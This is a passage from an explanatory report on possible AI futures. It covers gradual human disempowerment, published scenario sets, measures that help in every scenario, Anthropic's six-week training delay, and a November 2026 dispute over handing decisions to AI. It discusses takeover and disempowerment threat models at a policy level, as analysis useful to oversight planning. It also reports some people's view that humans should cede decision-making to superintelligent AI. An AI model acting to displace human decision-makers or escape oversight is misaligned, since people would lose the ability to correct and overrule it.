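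Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out organised resistance and political conflict. The accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that would limit it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that happens because people expect advanced AI. This break could come before the AI itself. Similarly, a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it.

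Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for people to resist. But they don't estimate how strong either side would be, so Jedlička has good reason to doubt that the slide would be as smooth as they describe. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, though, since a violent conflict over AI would also be a disaster.

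### How published scenarios divide the future

Several organisations have written sets of scenarios to help governments plan. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations that differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates. The Centre started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The Centre discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It left out futures in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale harm because they were less useful for planning, not because they were unlikely. The number of bad endings therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

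In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) distinguished their scenarios only by the speed of AI progress. The last column of the table gives the length of software task they suggest AI would complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Scenario | What AI would need from people | Software tasks |
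|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Detailed instructions and checking | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks and review of important decisions | 2 days |
| Progress continues | General directions and limits | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Collaboration where necessary, as AI pursues and revises broad goals | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress. The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and its stalled scenario is already out of date for software. By May 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of about 16 hours, four times that scenario's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumed.

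The OECD's scenarios describe how fast AI progresses up to 2030, whereas the singularity and the limited singularity differ in where AI ends up. If AI accelerated until 2029 and then stopped near human level, it would fit both the OECD's fastest scenario and the limited singularity. Some of the OECD's variants are closer to an uneven plateau. In one, AI excels at many kinds of digital work but can't reliably learn anything new after its training.

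Neither set includes a change in people's unaided abilities. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, but they do not consider whether the human level might fall. The Centre started with 25 factors, including public backlash and unemployment, but none tracks human skill. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does combine AI progress with trends in talent, though workers can get better at using AI while getting worse at working without it. The British government has also published five scenarios, ranging from slow progress to take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* notes that the real future may contain elements of all of them.

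### Measures that help in every scenario

Nobody knows which combination of scenarios will occur, so the safest measures are those that would be useful in all of them. One is to keep human experts in practice. They could check machines if AI growth ran away, do the work machines do badly if AI plateaued, and teach others if human skills declined.

Practice without AI could harm real patients, however, because AI support helped doctors find more cancers in the Swedish breast-screening trial. A doctor could instead examine each scan before seeing the AI's marks, though this would lose some of the time that AI saves.

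If a profession can keep up only a fifth of its old practice, it may do better to concentrate that practice in a few people. In the simple model of a fading skill, spreading it evenly over 100 engineers would eventually leave each with a fifth of their full skill. Giving it all to 20 would keep those 20 fully skilled, and they could check the machines and train others. This wouldn't work for reading or arithmetic, which everyone needs.

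Governments can also test what people can do without AI. Repeated tests of the same skills would show whether those skills were declining and in which groups. Testing should start soon, while many people who learned their jobs before chatbots are still working. Kulveit and colleagues would track influence as well as skill, using measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

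A third useful measure is to monitor how fast AI research is moving, as METR did at Anthropic. If research kept accelerating, governments would have some warning of a runaway. If it slowed year after year despite growing investment, that would be early evidence of a plateau, and schools could plan around the skills that machines still lacked. Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without one, a series of modest advances might never convince people that something serious was happening. "Labour" would need a careful definition, because AI can write most of a company's code while doing little important research alone.

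Other measures are useful mainly in one scenario. An agreement to share the gains from superintelligence has no effect if nobody builds it. A five-year apprenticeship in tasks that AI does badly is worthwhile only if AI still does them badly when it ends. A brain implant that adds a fixed amount of ability can keep people level with AI only if AI stops improving. Chatbots that give pupils hints instead of answers may protect learning, but they would do almost nothing to slow runaway AI growth.

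Preparing for one scenario can make another worse. Forethought wants officials to start using the best AI systems now, so that governments can keep up if progress accelerates. If those officials stop exercising their own judgement, the policy will add to human intellectual decline.

### The delay and the dispute of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

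In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its decision does not bind its competitors. The delay may still be worthwhile if better security prevents someone from stealing a model. But a delay by one company gives governments almost no extra time to respond.

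Forethought considers several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Safety rules could do it, but they would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they would favour countries that ignored them. A less obvious proposal is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers make some of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to make all at once. That would call for faster research today rather than a pause, and it would backfire if the early progress only brought the dangerous period closer.

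A few days before Amodei's announcement, a dispute broke out over how much power people should hand to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

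The argument fits Jedlička's claim that people will react to superintelligence before it exists. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and a government, but gradual disempowerment happens between those extremes. A city might let AI time its traffic lights, then plan its bus routes, then draft its transport budget. Each of these is only a task, but together they could leave the city with no official able to propose a different plan.

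A better test may be whether people can overrule a machine's decision. That requires both the legal right to do so and someone who knows enough to use that right well. Such knowledge will be hardest to maintain under runaway AI growth, because people will have less reason to practise making decisions as machines get better at it.
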